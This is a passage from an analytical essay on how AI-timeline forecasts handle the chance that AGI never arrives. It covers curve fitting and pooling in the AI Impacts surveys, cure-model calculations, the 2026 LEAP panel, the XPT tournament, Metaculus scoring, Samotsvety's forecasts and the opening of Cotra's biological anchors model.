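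When a gamma curve can't match all three points, the least-squares fit tends to match two and miss the third. In the worst fits, the missed point was always the 10% or the 90% one. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This is about the worst kind of error for estimating the chance of "never", because the respondent had left a 10% chance for everything after year 150, including the possibility that the milestone never comes, and the fit reduced it to 0.02%.

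Squared error allows this because it counts only the distance between two probabilities. Moving from 90% to 99.98% costs about 0.01, and so does moving from 50% to 60%. Yet the first change turns a 1-in-10 doubt into a 1-in-5,000 doubt, while the second is a mild change of mind. Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead. For a stated probability p and a fitted probability q it is

−[p · ln q + (1 − p) · ln(1 − q)],

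which is smallest at q = p and grows without limit as q approaches 100% while p stays below it. By this measure the move from 90% to 99.98% costs about 26 times as much as the move from 50% to 60%. With the log loss, the gamma stopped ignoring the outer points.

He also tried the Weibull and the generalised gamma, which are standard distributions for waiting times. The generalised gamma has three parameters, but after extensive trials he concluded that it can't match three arbitrary points either. He prefers a set of "flexible distributions" of his own design, which always pass through the points. He published the fitted curves, but the full mathematical details are proprietary.

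Switching the loss function or the distribution family barely shifted the average curve, even though squared error gave extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the responses he examined. He says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small. The most likely reason he offers is that most of the fits were already acceptable.

The alternatives he reports are all ordinary distributions of dates, which reach 100% just as the gamma does. The comparison therefore shows that the choice among such distributions makes little difference to the pooled curve, but it doesn't test the effect of a never share, which would require a curve that levels off below 100%. If a respondent leaves 10% after year 150, the flexible distributions preserve that 10%, which is an improvement, but they still assign all of it to later dates.

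### How pooling treats a doubter

Adamczewski found that the method of combining respondents' answers mattered far more than the method of fitting curves to them. The surveys take the arithmetic mean of the probabilities for each year. He prefers the median, which for 2060 is the probability that half the curves exceed. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds of all n respondents together, takes the n-th root, and converts the result back into a probability.

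The third method gives extreme answers much more weight. In his example, the arithmetic mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and replacing the 1% with 0.1% lowers it only to 5.05%. The same change lowers the geometric mean of odds from 3.2% to 1.0%.

In a hypothetical panel of ten, nine members have the exponential curve with a median of 20 years. The tenth thinks the event will never happen, which the analyst records as an exponential with a median of 100 million years.

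| Pooling method | Pooled median | What the tenth member does to the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Median of probabilities | 20 years | nothing |
| Mean of probabilities | 23 years | holds it at 90% for millions of years |
| Geometric mean of odds | 53 years | delays it at every date |

With the mean, the tenth member has the same effect as a 10% probability that AGI never arrives, and the pooled median falls where the cure formula puts it for π = 0.9. A curve built this way can eventually reach 100% and still behave like one that doesn't over any period a reader cares about. With the median, one doubter in ten drops out of the result, and so would four in ten. With the geometric mean of odds, a single respondent at exactly 0% would keep the whole panel at 0% for ever.

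That last property made the geometric mean unusable here, because for nearly every year many of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. Adamczewski could apply it only after replacing extreme values with milder ones. When he raised all values below about 10% to that level and lowered all values above about 90% to that level, the result roughly matched the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean suits small panels whose members avoid extreme probabilities. While updating a literature review of AI timelines for the research group Epoch AI, Atkinson fitted a gamma curve to each forecast in one such set and pooled the curves using the geometric mean. The results were close to the original ones.

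For FAOL, the late part of the curve depends on whether the fitted probabilities are combined by mean or median. Adamczewski reports that the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%, so a pooled value of about 50% matches almost no respondent's curve. By 2500 most of the curves are close to certainty, but a sizeable minority are still low enough to pull down the mean. When he reran the data using the old method, he got a 20% chance of FAOL by 2051, 50% by 2110 (the paper's own figure is 2116) and 80% by 2843.

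An exponential curve with its median in 2110 would reach 80% around 2225, more than six hundred years sooner than the pooled curve. The pooled curve is so flat because it includes people whose individual curves sit centuries or more away. Some of them gave late dates themselves, with 15% of the fixed-probabilities group naming 500 years or more for a 90% chance. Others are probably the respondents with zeros, whose late dates came from the fitting program. The year 2843 therefore reflects both respondents' opinions and the fitting method, and the published data do not show how much each contributes. It does not mean that researchers expect full automation in the twenty-ninth century.

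In his own summary, he uses the median and merges the two milestones because he considers them nearly the same event. This gives 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He also recommends quoting the 20% and 80% dates rather than the 50% date alone. This conveys the uncertainty better, but allowing for some probability that the milestone is never reached would move the 80% date most, and the median hides the respondents most likely to assign such a probability. His chart partly makes up for this with a shaded band for the middle half of the respondents, which in 2103 runs from 25% to 100%.

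### Three curves through the same averages

Neither the surveys nor the reanalysis used a curve that leaves some probability that HLMI never arrives, so the calculation below does. Unlike the survey's method, it fits curves directly to the mean fixed-years answers from 2023, which Adamczewski lists, rather than to each respondent's answers. For HLMI, these means are 18.3% within 10 years, 34.7% within 20 and 54.6% within 40.

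The first curve is an exponential, which must reach 100%. The second is the defective Gompertz, and the third is a cure model, which multiplies an exponential with rate r by π. The exponential has one parameter and passes exactly through the latest point, the 40-year answer. The other two curves have two parameters each and pass exactly through the latest two points, the 20-year and 40-year answers.

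| HLMI curve | 10, 20 and 40 years | Median | Within 100 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (rate 0.0197) | 17.9%, 32.6%, 54.6% | 2058 | 86% | 0% |
| Defective Gompertz (B = 2.90, k = 0.0080) | 19.9%, 34.7%, 54.6% | 2057 | 80% | 6% |
| Cure model (π = 0.81, r = 0.028) | 19.7%, 34.7%, 54.6% | 2057 | 76% | 19% |

All three curves stay within about two percentage points of the stated averages, which is much less than the difference between the two forms of the question. Their medians are within a year of one another and agree with the 34 years that Grace and colleagues obtained for the fixed-years group by fitting and averaging individual gammas. But the probability they give to AGI never arriving ranges from zero to 19%, and the survey answers give no reason to prefer one of the three values over the others.

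The estimated probability that HLMI never arrives depends on the fitting method, even when the formula stays the same. Fitting by least squares, which gives the 10-year answer as much weight as the others, lowers it from 6% to about 1% in the Gompertz model and from 19% to about 13% in the cure model. The medians move by less than a year. A reported "6% chance that HLMI never arrives" would therefore mostly reflect a choice about how to weight a gap of 1.5 percentage points at year 10.

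The mean answers for FAOL are 6.0% within 10 years, 12.3% within 20 and 24.7% within 50. The same three curves fit these answers at least as closely, but this time their medians differ.

| FAOL curve | 10, 20 and 50 years | Median | Within 100 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (rate 0.0057) | 5.5%, 10.7%, 24.7% | 2145 | 43% | 0% |
| Defective Gompertz (B = 0.70, k = 0.0105) | 6.7%, 12.3%, 24.7% | about 2580 | 36% | 50% |
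| Cure model (π = 0.44, r = 0.016) | 6.6%, 12.3%, 24.7% | none | 36% | 56% |

The Gompertz curve levels off at 50.1%, just high enough to have a median, which is more than five centuries away. The mean answer for 50 years is 24.66%, and rounding it to 24.7% before fitting makes the median about 150 years earlier. A least-squares fit raises the ceiling to about 56% and puts the median a little over 200 years after the survey, while the cure model, with a ceiling of about 49%, still has no median. The survey answers are therefore compatible with both a median of 2145 and no median.

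The never share affects the two medians differently because of where the stated points lie. For HLMI, the averages are below 50% at 20 years and above it at 40, so any rising curve consistent with them has its median between 2043 and 2063, whatever it does afterwards. For FAOL, the highest stated average is about 25%, so the median depends on how the curve rises from there to 50%, over years that nobody in this group was asked about. When the stated points lie on both sides of 50%, the never share cannot move the median outside the interval between them. The median still depends on how the question is asked, and the other form of the question halves the waiting time for HLMI.

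The published FAOL date of 2116 is better supported than the second table suggests, because half of the respondents directly named a year for 50% probability. But the pooled curve also depends on the other half's curves in 2116, 93 years after the survey, and the last date those respondents considered was 2073. If some of them meant "never", their curves are too high in 2116 and the published median is too early. It is impossible to tell by how much without asking them.

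Taken literally, the fits also imply that the same population gives HLMI at most a 19% chance of never arriving and FAOL around a 50% chance, although machines that do every task better and more cheaply should make it easy to automate every occupation. One legitimate reason for a difference is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume no major disruption of science, so the 50% for FAOL can include the chance of a catastrophe. Catastrophe could explain the whole gap only if respondents were very pessimistic about the coming centuries. Grace and colleagues suggest other explanations, including that respondents took FAOL to require the actual adoption of AI, or that thinking through particular jobs first made them more cautious.

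Articles that give a date from the 2023 survey usually give only the HLMI date, which is the more robust of the two. Adamczewski looked through 20 articles that cited the survey and found that seven gave a date for at least one of the milestones, and six of those gave only the date for HLMI.

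## The 2026 LEAP survey: a chance of AGI before 2100, then a date

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and studies their accuracy, asked how likely AGI was before 2100, and then in which year it would come if it did. Asking for a probability first let people who doubt that AGI will ever arrive give a meaningful answer, which they can't easily do when a question asks only for dates.

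The respondents belong to the institute's expert panel, LEAP, which began in June 2025 and answers a new set of questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a white paper on the first three waves, lists 339 experts, including AI scientists, economists and people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes about 60 "superforecasters", who earned the title by forecasting accurately in earlier geopolitical tournaments.

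The AGI questions were in the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This definition is easier to meet than the definition of HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys, because it leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person.

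The panelists forecast whether and when a majority of the panel would agree that AGI exists, rather than the arrival of AGI itself. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100 and, if it does come by then, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The 80% and 2050 are the figures used earlier to illustrate the conversion rule. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

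### From two answers to one curve

Together, these two questions form a mixture cure model. The first answer acts as the multiplier, and the second gives the curve G. But the panel's 80% covers only the years before 2100, so it is a lower limit on π for the event the panelists forecast.

Multiplying the dated probabilities by 80% gives the unconditional curve.

| Date | If agreement comes before 2100 | Unconditional |
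|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| about 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| end of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The 2057 date comes from drawing a straight line between the answers for 2050 and 2065. Using a smooth curve instead changes the date by no more than a year or so.

It is tempting to read the seven years between 2050 and 2057 as the price of allowing for "never". They need not be. The 2050 median leaves out every future in which AGI comes after 2100, as well as those in which it never comes, and late arrivals alone could explain the whole gap. Two curves fitted to the unconditional column, with time counted from 2026, show this. One is a lognormal with a median of 31 years and σ = 1.03, which has no never share. The other uses a Weibull distribution multiplied by an ever probability of 0.85:

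F(t) = 0.85 · (1 − exp(−(t/33.9)^1.36)).

| Curve | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 | 2100 | Median | 2200 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 20% | 40% | 59% | 80% | 2057 | 95% | 0% |
| Weibull with π = 0.85 | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 2057 | 85% | 15% |

The curves are nearly identical up to 2100 and have the same median. The 15% chance that AGI never arrives is only an illustration, since the answers are compatible with any value from zero to 20%.

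### What the last 20% contains

The remaining 20% includes the usual cases, in which AGI arrives after 2100 or never arrives, and also futures in which AGI exists but most panelists do not agree that it does.

The institute asks about the panel's opinion because experts may well disagree about whether a given system is AGI, and a vote settles how to score the forecast. But forecasting a vote is different from forecasting the thing voted on, and the institute had already confused the two. In 2025 it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. As the pseudonymous writer titotal explained in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the institute had actually asked experts what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description. The institute then corrected its wording.

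The size of the difference depends on how much the respondent trusts the panel. In an example from titotal, someone thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. They expect the panel to pick "rapid" 90% of the time if progress is rapid and 20% of the time if it is slower. They should therefore give a 36% chance that the panel picks "rapid" (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36).

The Wave 8 question avoids part of the problem, because it asks for the probability that most panelists agree rather than for a percentage of panelists. The trust problem remains, but at high probabilities it tends to make answers understate an expert's belief in AGI instead of overstating it. Suppose an expert thinks the panel will be wrong 10% of the time, whether or not AGI exists. An answer of 80% then corresponds to an 87.5% belief that AGI will exist before 2100. The remaining 20% includes almost 9 percentage points for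 cases where AGI exists but the panel fails to acknowledge it.

An expert who worries mainly about false alarms would instead give an answer higher than their belief in AGI. If the panel never misses real AGI but has a 20% chance of declaring it when it hasn't arrived, an answer of 80% corresponds to a 75% belief in AGI. So the survey's 20% is a firm upper limit on the probability that the panel never agrees, but only a rough one on the probability that AGI never arrives. Asking directly about AGI alongside the scoreable question would remove the doubt, as titotal recommended for the earlier question.

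### Medians that belong to different people

Another weakness of the 40% for 2050 is that it may not match what the median expert thinks. It is the product of the median answers to two questions, and the two medians may come from different experts.

Suppose three panelists answer 95%, 80% and 50% to the first question, and their conditional curves give 80%, 50% and 30% by 2050, not necessarily in the same order. The medians are 80% and 50% however the answers pair up, so their product is always 40%.

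| How the answers pair up | Each person's probability by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 95% with 80%, 80% with 50%, 50% with 30% | 76%, 40%, 15% | 40% |
| 95% with 50%, 80% with 80%, 50% with 30% | 47.5%, 64%, 15% | 47.5% |
| 95% with 80%, 80% with 30%, 50% with 50% | 76%, 24%, 25% | 25% |

The shortcut works if the people who doubt AGI most also expect it latest, as in the first row. That pattern seems the most natural, but someone could also believe that AGI will come within 20 years or not at all, perhaps because they expect current methods either to succeed or to run into a permanent obstacle. Averages have the same problem unless the two sets of answers are uncorrelated.

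The institute could settle this from the individual answers by multiplying each expert's two answers before taking a median or a mean. It has done similar work before, in the white paper's appendix on pooled distributions, and it attributes about half of the variation in its forecasts to disagreement between experts. The individual answers would also show how many experts put the probability of AGI before 2100 below 50%. Those experts have no median date this century, but the second question still required them to give one. Even the full data would not show how each expert divides the remaining probability between "after 2100" and "never", which would require a third question.

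### How the condition gets lost

The survey puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%, so the obvious summary, "Experts expect AGI by 2050", is wrong. The institute's announcement, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, makes this mistake more likely because one of its headings reports "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" without saying that the forecast is conditional, although the text under the heading does.

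*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to score a forecast of AGI in 2027, also omits the condition. Its list of key points praises forecasters who define AGI before dating it and repeats the LEAP definition, including the limit on cost, but gives 2050 as the panel's median date without mentioning the 80% or the vote.

The difference here is only seven years and ten percentage points because the first answer, 80%, is fairly high. If the first answer were 55% and the conditional dates stayed the same, the unconditional median would fall in the 2080s, and a headline of "2050" would be badly misleading.

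### The 2022 tournament: 25% left over, or 5%

Four years earlier, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the institute had asked superforecasters about advanced AI in two ways, and their answers left very different amounts of probability for the distant future. The tournament's 169 forecasters, 80 of them superforecasters, debated long-term risks in teams for four months. They stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

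In one question, forecasters estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2012–2013 poll, would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the median superforecaster gave 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The remaining 25% or so covers the possibilities that AGI arrives after 2100, that it never arrives, and that it arrives but Bostrom is not convinced.

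The second question asked for the date of the first "advanced AI", a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. Forecasters gave the years by which they saw a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of its arrival. The superforecasters' medians were 2035, 2060 and 2120, which leaves 5% for everything after 2120.

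The wider group of experts showed a similar gap. They put the chance of Bostrom's agreement by 2100 at 85%, but their 95th-percentile date for advanced AI was 2097.

The simplest explanation is that the two milestones differ. A system could pass all four tests without being able to do most people's jobs, and Hadshar notes that superforecasters seem to have treated advanced AI as the lower bar. The distinction is easy to miss in summaries such as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which describes the date question as a 25% chance of "AGI" by 2048, using the same definition as the forecasting site Metaculus. But according to Hadshar, the tournament used only some of the criteria in Metaculus's stricter question.

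The other explanation is the date format, which capped the chance of never at 5% for anyone who named a 95% date, just as the 90% dates in the AI Impacts surveys capped it at 10%. According to one team's summary of its discussion, at least one forecaster answered "never achieved" at the high end, on the grounds that human extinction was more than 5% likely at long dates. Another comment from the same team was that the question might not resolve if researchers lost interest in *Montezuma's Revenge* and tested their systems on some other game. A few such answers would not move the group's median, so they don't show up in the published figure of 2120.

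Each explanation can be expressed as a calculation. The second row below gives the advanced AI probabilities from lognormal curves drawn between the stated dates, including the 25% point at 2048. The third row lengthens every waiting time by 30%, as a harder milestone might. The fourth multiplies the probabilities by 0.82, as if the date format had left out an 18% chance that advanced AI never arrives.

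| | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI (stated) | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Advanced AI (from the dates) | 29% | 89% |
| Advanced AI, waiting times 30% longer | 17% | 79% |
| Advanced AI, multiplied by 0.82 | 24% | 73% |

Both adjustments bring the numbers within about four percentage points of the Bostrom answers, so the figures themselves can't decide the matter.

Other evidence from the tournament suggests that the definition could easily account for the whole gap. In a follow-up survey, 78 superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that AGI would arrive by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. The Bostrom answers imply a chance of more than 40% by the same year. Both questions asked for probabilities, so the date format can't explain that difference. The comparison isn't clean, though, because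 the follow-up offered no reward for accuracy and had more respondents.

The format probably contributed too, as it did in the AI Impacts surveys, where researchers who gave dates expected HLMI much sooner than those who gave probabilities. Definitions probably explain much of the gap. The 5% is very little evidence of whether superforecasters believed AGI would never arrive, because the question's format imposed that figure.

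The Bostrom question yields an unconditional median. A lognormal through its answers for 2050 and 2100 reaches 50% around 2071, and Henshall's (2024) *Time* article, *When Might AI Outsmart Us?*, gave 2070 as the superforecasters' date. The LEAP superforecasters' date of 2047 is conditional. If their curve has the same shape as the experts', their unconditional date is about 2053, which makes the shift about 18 years. Comparing 2070 directly with 2047 would give 23 years.

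Forecasters had good reason to move their dates earlier. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 of the tournament's short-term questions in 2025, it found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) shows that the LEAP panel has since made the same error. Todd, a member of the panel and more optimistic than most of it, had forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. AI had reached 94% by September. The panel's AGI dates may well be too late for the same reason.

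Superforecasters' probability that AGI would not arrive by 2100 fell only from 25% in 2022 to 20% in 2026, a much smaller change than the shift in their dates. If the 25% had been just the slow tail of the lognormal curve, moving the median earlier, to 2053, with the same spread would have cut it to about 7%. Perhaps these forecasters reserve some probability for obstacles that faster progress does not remove, such as a catastrophe or a permanent ban. But the two groups' questions used different definitions and different judges, and the 2026 group may have given 80% for AGI by 2100 as a round number meaning "probably".

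## Community forecasts: Metaculus and Samotsvety

Forecasters on the website Metaculus draw their own probability curves, which do not have to reach 100% by the last date on the chart. They can therefore express doubt that AGI will ever arrive, which is awkward to do in the AI Impacts surveys. Few seem to use the option much. In February 2025 the community gave only a 1.7% chance that AGI would arrive after 2199 or never. Two years earlier, two of the eight forecasters in a group called Samotsvety put the chance of "never" alone at 10% to 20%.

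### How a date question works

A Metaculus forecaster builds a probability curve by combining up to five logistic distributions, which look much like bell curves, and uses sliders to set the position, width and weight of each. The forecaster therefore specifies the whole curve, whereas survey respondents state only a few points and an analyst has to guess the shape between them.

Each bound of a Metaculus question's range is either closed or open. Metaculus uses a closed bound when outcomes beyond it are impossible, such as a vote share above 100%. If the upper bound is open, forecasters can put probability beyond the last date by pushing a hump of the distribution all the way to the right. Someone who gives AGI an 85% chance of ever arriving could place one hump in the 2030s with a weight of 85%, and push a second hump, with the other 15%, off the end of the chart. The forecaster has then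 used the sliders to build a mixture cure model and set π directly.

If the event has not happened by the upper bound, the question resolves as later than that date. One question asked when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly, with an upper bound of March 29, 2022. The booster had not flown by then, so the question resolved as "> March 29, 2022". It flew in April 2023. Someone who had expected a flight in 2023 and someone who had expected none at all would have been equally right.

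Metaculus' main AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has an open upper bound at December 25, 2199 and closes the day before. The probability beyond that bound includes both AGI that arrives after another 173 years of possible research and AGI that never arrives, but it should be closer to a true "never" than the probability remaining at 2100. It also includes any AGI that its makers keep secret, because a system must be "devised, tested, and publicly announced" to qualify.

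Metaculus pools the forecasts by taking each person's latest curve and giving newer ones more weight. It ranks the curves from oldest (n = 1) to newest and weights each in proportion to e^√n. Among 1,900 standing forecasts, the newest 60 or so carry half the weight. By default a forecast expires after a tenth of the question's lifetime, or almost 18 years here, but it counts for very little long before that.

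Metaculus describes its community prediction as a weighted median, but for questions answered with probability curves it says "weighted aggregate", which seems to mean an average of the curves. The choice affects how much doubters' forecasts count, as it did when Adamczewski pooled the AI Impacts answers. In an average, the 1.7% could come from every forecaster giving 1.7%, or from about one in 60 (by weight) being nearly sure that AGI won't arrive by 2199 while the rest give as little as the site allows.

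### How much probability lies above the bound

The share above the bound used to be much larger. In a literature review of AI timelines, Epoch AI recorded the community's October 2022 forecast as 83% by 2100 and 90% by 2193, which leaves about 10% for later or never. The 2193 date probably came from the community's own curve. Epoch filled some gaps in its table with gamma curves, but a gamma curve fitted to the other probabilities it lists for Metaculus would reach 90% around 2110.

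By December 2024, Metaculus showed a 2.7% probability above the bound, with a median of January 2032. By February 2025, that probability had fallen to 1.7% and the median had moved to April 2030. Rapid progress in AI had presumably persuaded some people that AGI was possible. That progress is a weaker reason to think extinction or a permanent ban less likely.

The weighting could explain part of the fall from 2.7% to 1.7%. Between those two readings, the number of forecasters rose by 62, from 1,437 to 1,499. If nobody else had updated, the newcomers' forecasts would have had more than half the weight, so the drop could easily reflect who visited the page that winter.

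Metaculus' question on an easier milestone, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), had almost the same share of probability above its upper bound. In July 2025 its median was May 2027, with 1.5% after the start of 2200. If these tails reflected forecasters' considered beliefs about "never", the harder milestone should have a clearly larger tail, because more of what it requires could be impossible and there is more time for something to stop it.

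Part of the tail exists because Metaculus requires every forecast to leave at least 0.1% beyond an open bound. The effect is clearest at the early end of the weakly general AI question, where the community gave a 0.1% chance that such a system had been announced before March 2020, although everyone knew it had not.

In a related Metaculus question, *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first…* (2020), people predicted the AGI date that leading forecasters would give two years later. The question resolved as June 2030. The predictions put only 1.1% above 2110, the last date available, but that isn't an estimate of the probability that AGI never arrives. Someone certain that AGI is impossible could sincerely have put almost nothing above 2110 if they thought the top forecasters disagreed with them.

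Taken literally, the 1.7% limit puts the community's π at 98.3% or more. How far to trust that figure depends on whether forecasters had a reason to set the last few percentage points carefully.

### What the scoring rewards

Metaculus' scoring formally gives forecasters a reason to report their true probability that a question will resolve above its upper bound. The site uses a logarithmic score, which is "proper", meaning that people get the best score on average by stating what they believe. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, if a question resolves above its upper bound, the site scores forecasters on the total probability they put there, as if they had answered a yes-or-no question about it.

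In practice, the probability a forecaster puts above the bound has very little effect on their score. Suppose two people have curves of the same shape, but one puts 2% above the bound and the other 20%. If AGI arrives in November 2030, the second person has given the right date 18% less probability, so their score is at most 20 points lower at any one moment. But Metaculus averages scores over the scheduled life of the question, up to 2199, and scores the time after an early resolution as zero. For forecasts made in late 2026, this reduces the difference to less than half a point. The median score on this scale, for questions with curves, is 3 points.

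The cautious forecaster gave ten times the probability to AGI not arriving by the end of 2199, so they would beat the other forecaster by about 2.3 units of log score if it doesn't arrive by then and lose by 0.2 if it does. The site would award the points for non-arrival around 2200, when nobody would be left to receive them if the reason was human extinction.

Medals don't help either. Metaculus assigns each question to a period of 1, 2, 5, 10 or more years by its scheduled closing date, and a question that closes early stays in its original period (*Medals FAQ*). A question that runs from 2020 to 2199 fits only a period of about 180 years, so nobody alive today can expect it to count towards an accuracy medal, even if AGI arrives next year.

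Forecasters with limited patience will concentrate on the 2030s, where the curve is steep and other people will look, even though many surely care about being right for its own sake. The 1.7% can be taken at face value only if they also thought hard about the difference between 2% and 10% at the far end, with practically nothing at stake. I would treat it as a sign that few forecasters think about "never" at all.

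### How much the median could move

On October 26, 2026, the median forecast for Metaculus's main AGI question was November 8, 2030, with quartiles in March 2028 and October 2036. By early December, the median had moved about seven months earlier, to April 15, 2030.

The question's wording is unconditional, so a forecast that already allows for "never" needs no correction. If forecasters instead answered as if AGI were certain to arrive, their figures need converting. The next table, which is not from Metaculus, applies the conversion rule to the October figures. It uses a lognormal distribution that passes through the median and the upper quartile, with time counted from the day of the reading.

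| Ever probability π | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as published) | November 2030 | October 2036 |
| 0.9 | September 2031 | mid-2041 |
| 0.8 | around January 2033 | 2058 |

A 10% chance that AGI never arrives moves the median later by about ten months, and a 20% chance moves it by a little over two years. Drawing a straight line between the median and the upper quartile instead gives 16 months and three years, but these are probably overestimates because the curve should be steeper near the median. Either way, ignoring a 10% chance of "never" would matter about as much as the forecast's ordinary movement over a couple of months.

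The shift is small because the median is close. In a lognormal, a given never share lengthens the wait until the median by a fixed proportion, here about a fifth for π = 0.9 and a half for π = 0.8. The wait in October was four years. For full automation of labor in the 2023 AI Impacts survey it was 93 years, and the same proportions would add about 19 and 50 years. Those two numbers are only illustrations because the survey's curve has a different spread, but the shift would be much larger than on Metaculus for any reasonable spread. Even on Metaculus, though, a 20% never share would push the upper quartile back by more than two decades.

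### Samotsvety: two forecasters who wrote down "never"

Samotsvety is a team of forecasters with strong results on Metaculus and in forecasting contests, mostly on questions about politics and technology that resolve within a year. In January 2023, eight of them estimated when an AI system would pass an adversarial Turing test against a well-informed person with access to experts. In an adversarial test, the judges try hard to unmask the AI. The definition was to be read "in spirit". Their average probabilities were 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100 (Samotsvety, 2023).

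The group also asked its members for the years by which they gave AGI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Two members, F1 and F6, wrote "N/A" for the 90% year and explained in footnotes that their probability of AGI ever arriving was between 80% and 90%, so their π need not come from a fitted curve. The last column below is based on the footnotes for F1 and F6, and on the stated probabilities and dates for everyone else.

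| Forecaster | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 | Year of 90% | Never probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 75% | 78% | none | 10–20% |
| F3 | 70% | 87% | 2120 | up to 10% |
| F4 | 58% | 93% | 2088 | up to 7% |
| F5 | 73% | 91% | 2075 | up to 9% |
| F6 | 65% | 80% | none | 10–20% |
| F7 | 65% | 80% | 2250 | up to 10% |
| F8 | 50% | 70% | 2200 | up to 10% |
| F9 | 44% | 67% | 2250 | up to 10% |

F6 and F7 gave the same probabilities for 2050 and 2100, and their medians are 2035 and 2037, so the curves fitted to those answers would be nearly the same. But F7 assigns at least half of the remaining 20% to AGI arriving by 2250, while F6 assigns at least half of it to AGI never arriving. The disagreement showed only because they were also asked for the 90% year, and F6 refused to answer with a number.

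Both doubters gave catastrophe as their reason, rather than a belief that AGI is impossible. F1 cited disasters from which civilisation would not recover. F6 cited existential risks other than misaligned AI. F6 added that these risks grow as people use more advanced AI, for example in nuclear command and control.

Averaging the last column puts the group's probability that AGI never arrives between 2.5% and 12%. The probability left over at 2100 would alone have allowed anything up to 19%. The one extra question that the eight forecasters answered therefore narrows the range and raises its lower limit above zero, which their dated probabilities could not do.

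The published average for the 90% year, 2164, leaves out F1 and F6, who gave no year, just as Müller and Bostrom left out their "never" answers. The median of the six years given is 2160. Counting the two doubters' answers as later than any year raises the median to 2225. The 50% years are already unconditional, so they need no such adjustment. If F1's probability that AGI ever arrives (π) is 85%, F1's median conditional on arrival would be around 2031, compared with the stated 2034.

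### What the gamma refit changed

Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023) also posted the forecasts on an online forum, in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*. Atkinson replied there with the results of the gamma refit for Epoch's literature review: 28% by 2030, 59% by 2050 and 89% by 2100. Epoch describes the same procedure, also with eight forecasters, but gives 60% for 2050. The refit therefore changed the figure from 81% to 89% without any new opinions from the forecasters.

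Samotsvety's table includes a row that pools the stated probabilities by the geometric mean of odds without fitting any curves, so readers can consider the pooling separately from the curve fitting.

| Method | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the stated probabilities | 31% | 63% | 81% |
| Geometric mean of odds, no curves | 30% | 63% | 82% |
| Gamma curves, then geometric mean of odds | 28% | 59% | 89% |

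The pooling method accounts for one to two percentage points of the increase in the 2100 figure, and the gamma curves account for the other six or seven. The curves also lower the 2050 figure by about four points.

F1's answers show how this can happen. They rise steeply until 2050 and then gain only three points in the next half century, a pattern a gamma curve can't reproduce. The table below compares them with a least-squares gamma (shape 0.75, scale 30 years) and with a gamma of shape 3 and scale 3.2 years multiplied by π = 0.8, the low end of F1's range. Both curves are reconstructions, not Atkinson's output.

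| | 2028 | 2030 | 2034 | 2050 | 2100 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1's answers | 10% | 39% | 50% | 75% | 78% | 80–90% |
| Gamma | 26% | 33% | 44% | 71% | 95% | 100% |
| Gamma times 0.8 | 17% | 30% | 53% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

The plain gamma distribution leaves 5% for everything after 2100, although F1 gave "never" alone at least 10%. The better match in the last row is more informative than the improvement an extra parameter nearly always brings, because F1 supplied this parameter.

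Epoch warned that its extrapolation would miss some important features of what respondents believed, but its review still used the refitted 89% for Samotsvety instead of the group's own 82%. Epoch's staff gave Samotsvety 40% of the weight among the review's five judgment-based forecasts, more than any other, and the weighted result was 88% by 2100. Changing only Samotsvety's figure to 82% lowers that result to 85%.

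## Cotra's biological anchors model: a compute forecast that stops at 78% by 2100

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the landmark timeline model of the early 2020s. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI" (TAI) and when a developer could afford it. AI is transformative if it changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. TAI is an easier milestone than HLMI because the machines may work alongside people instead of replacing them.

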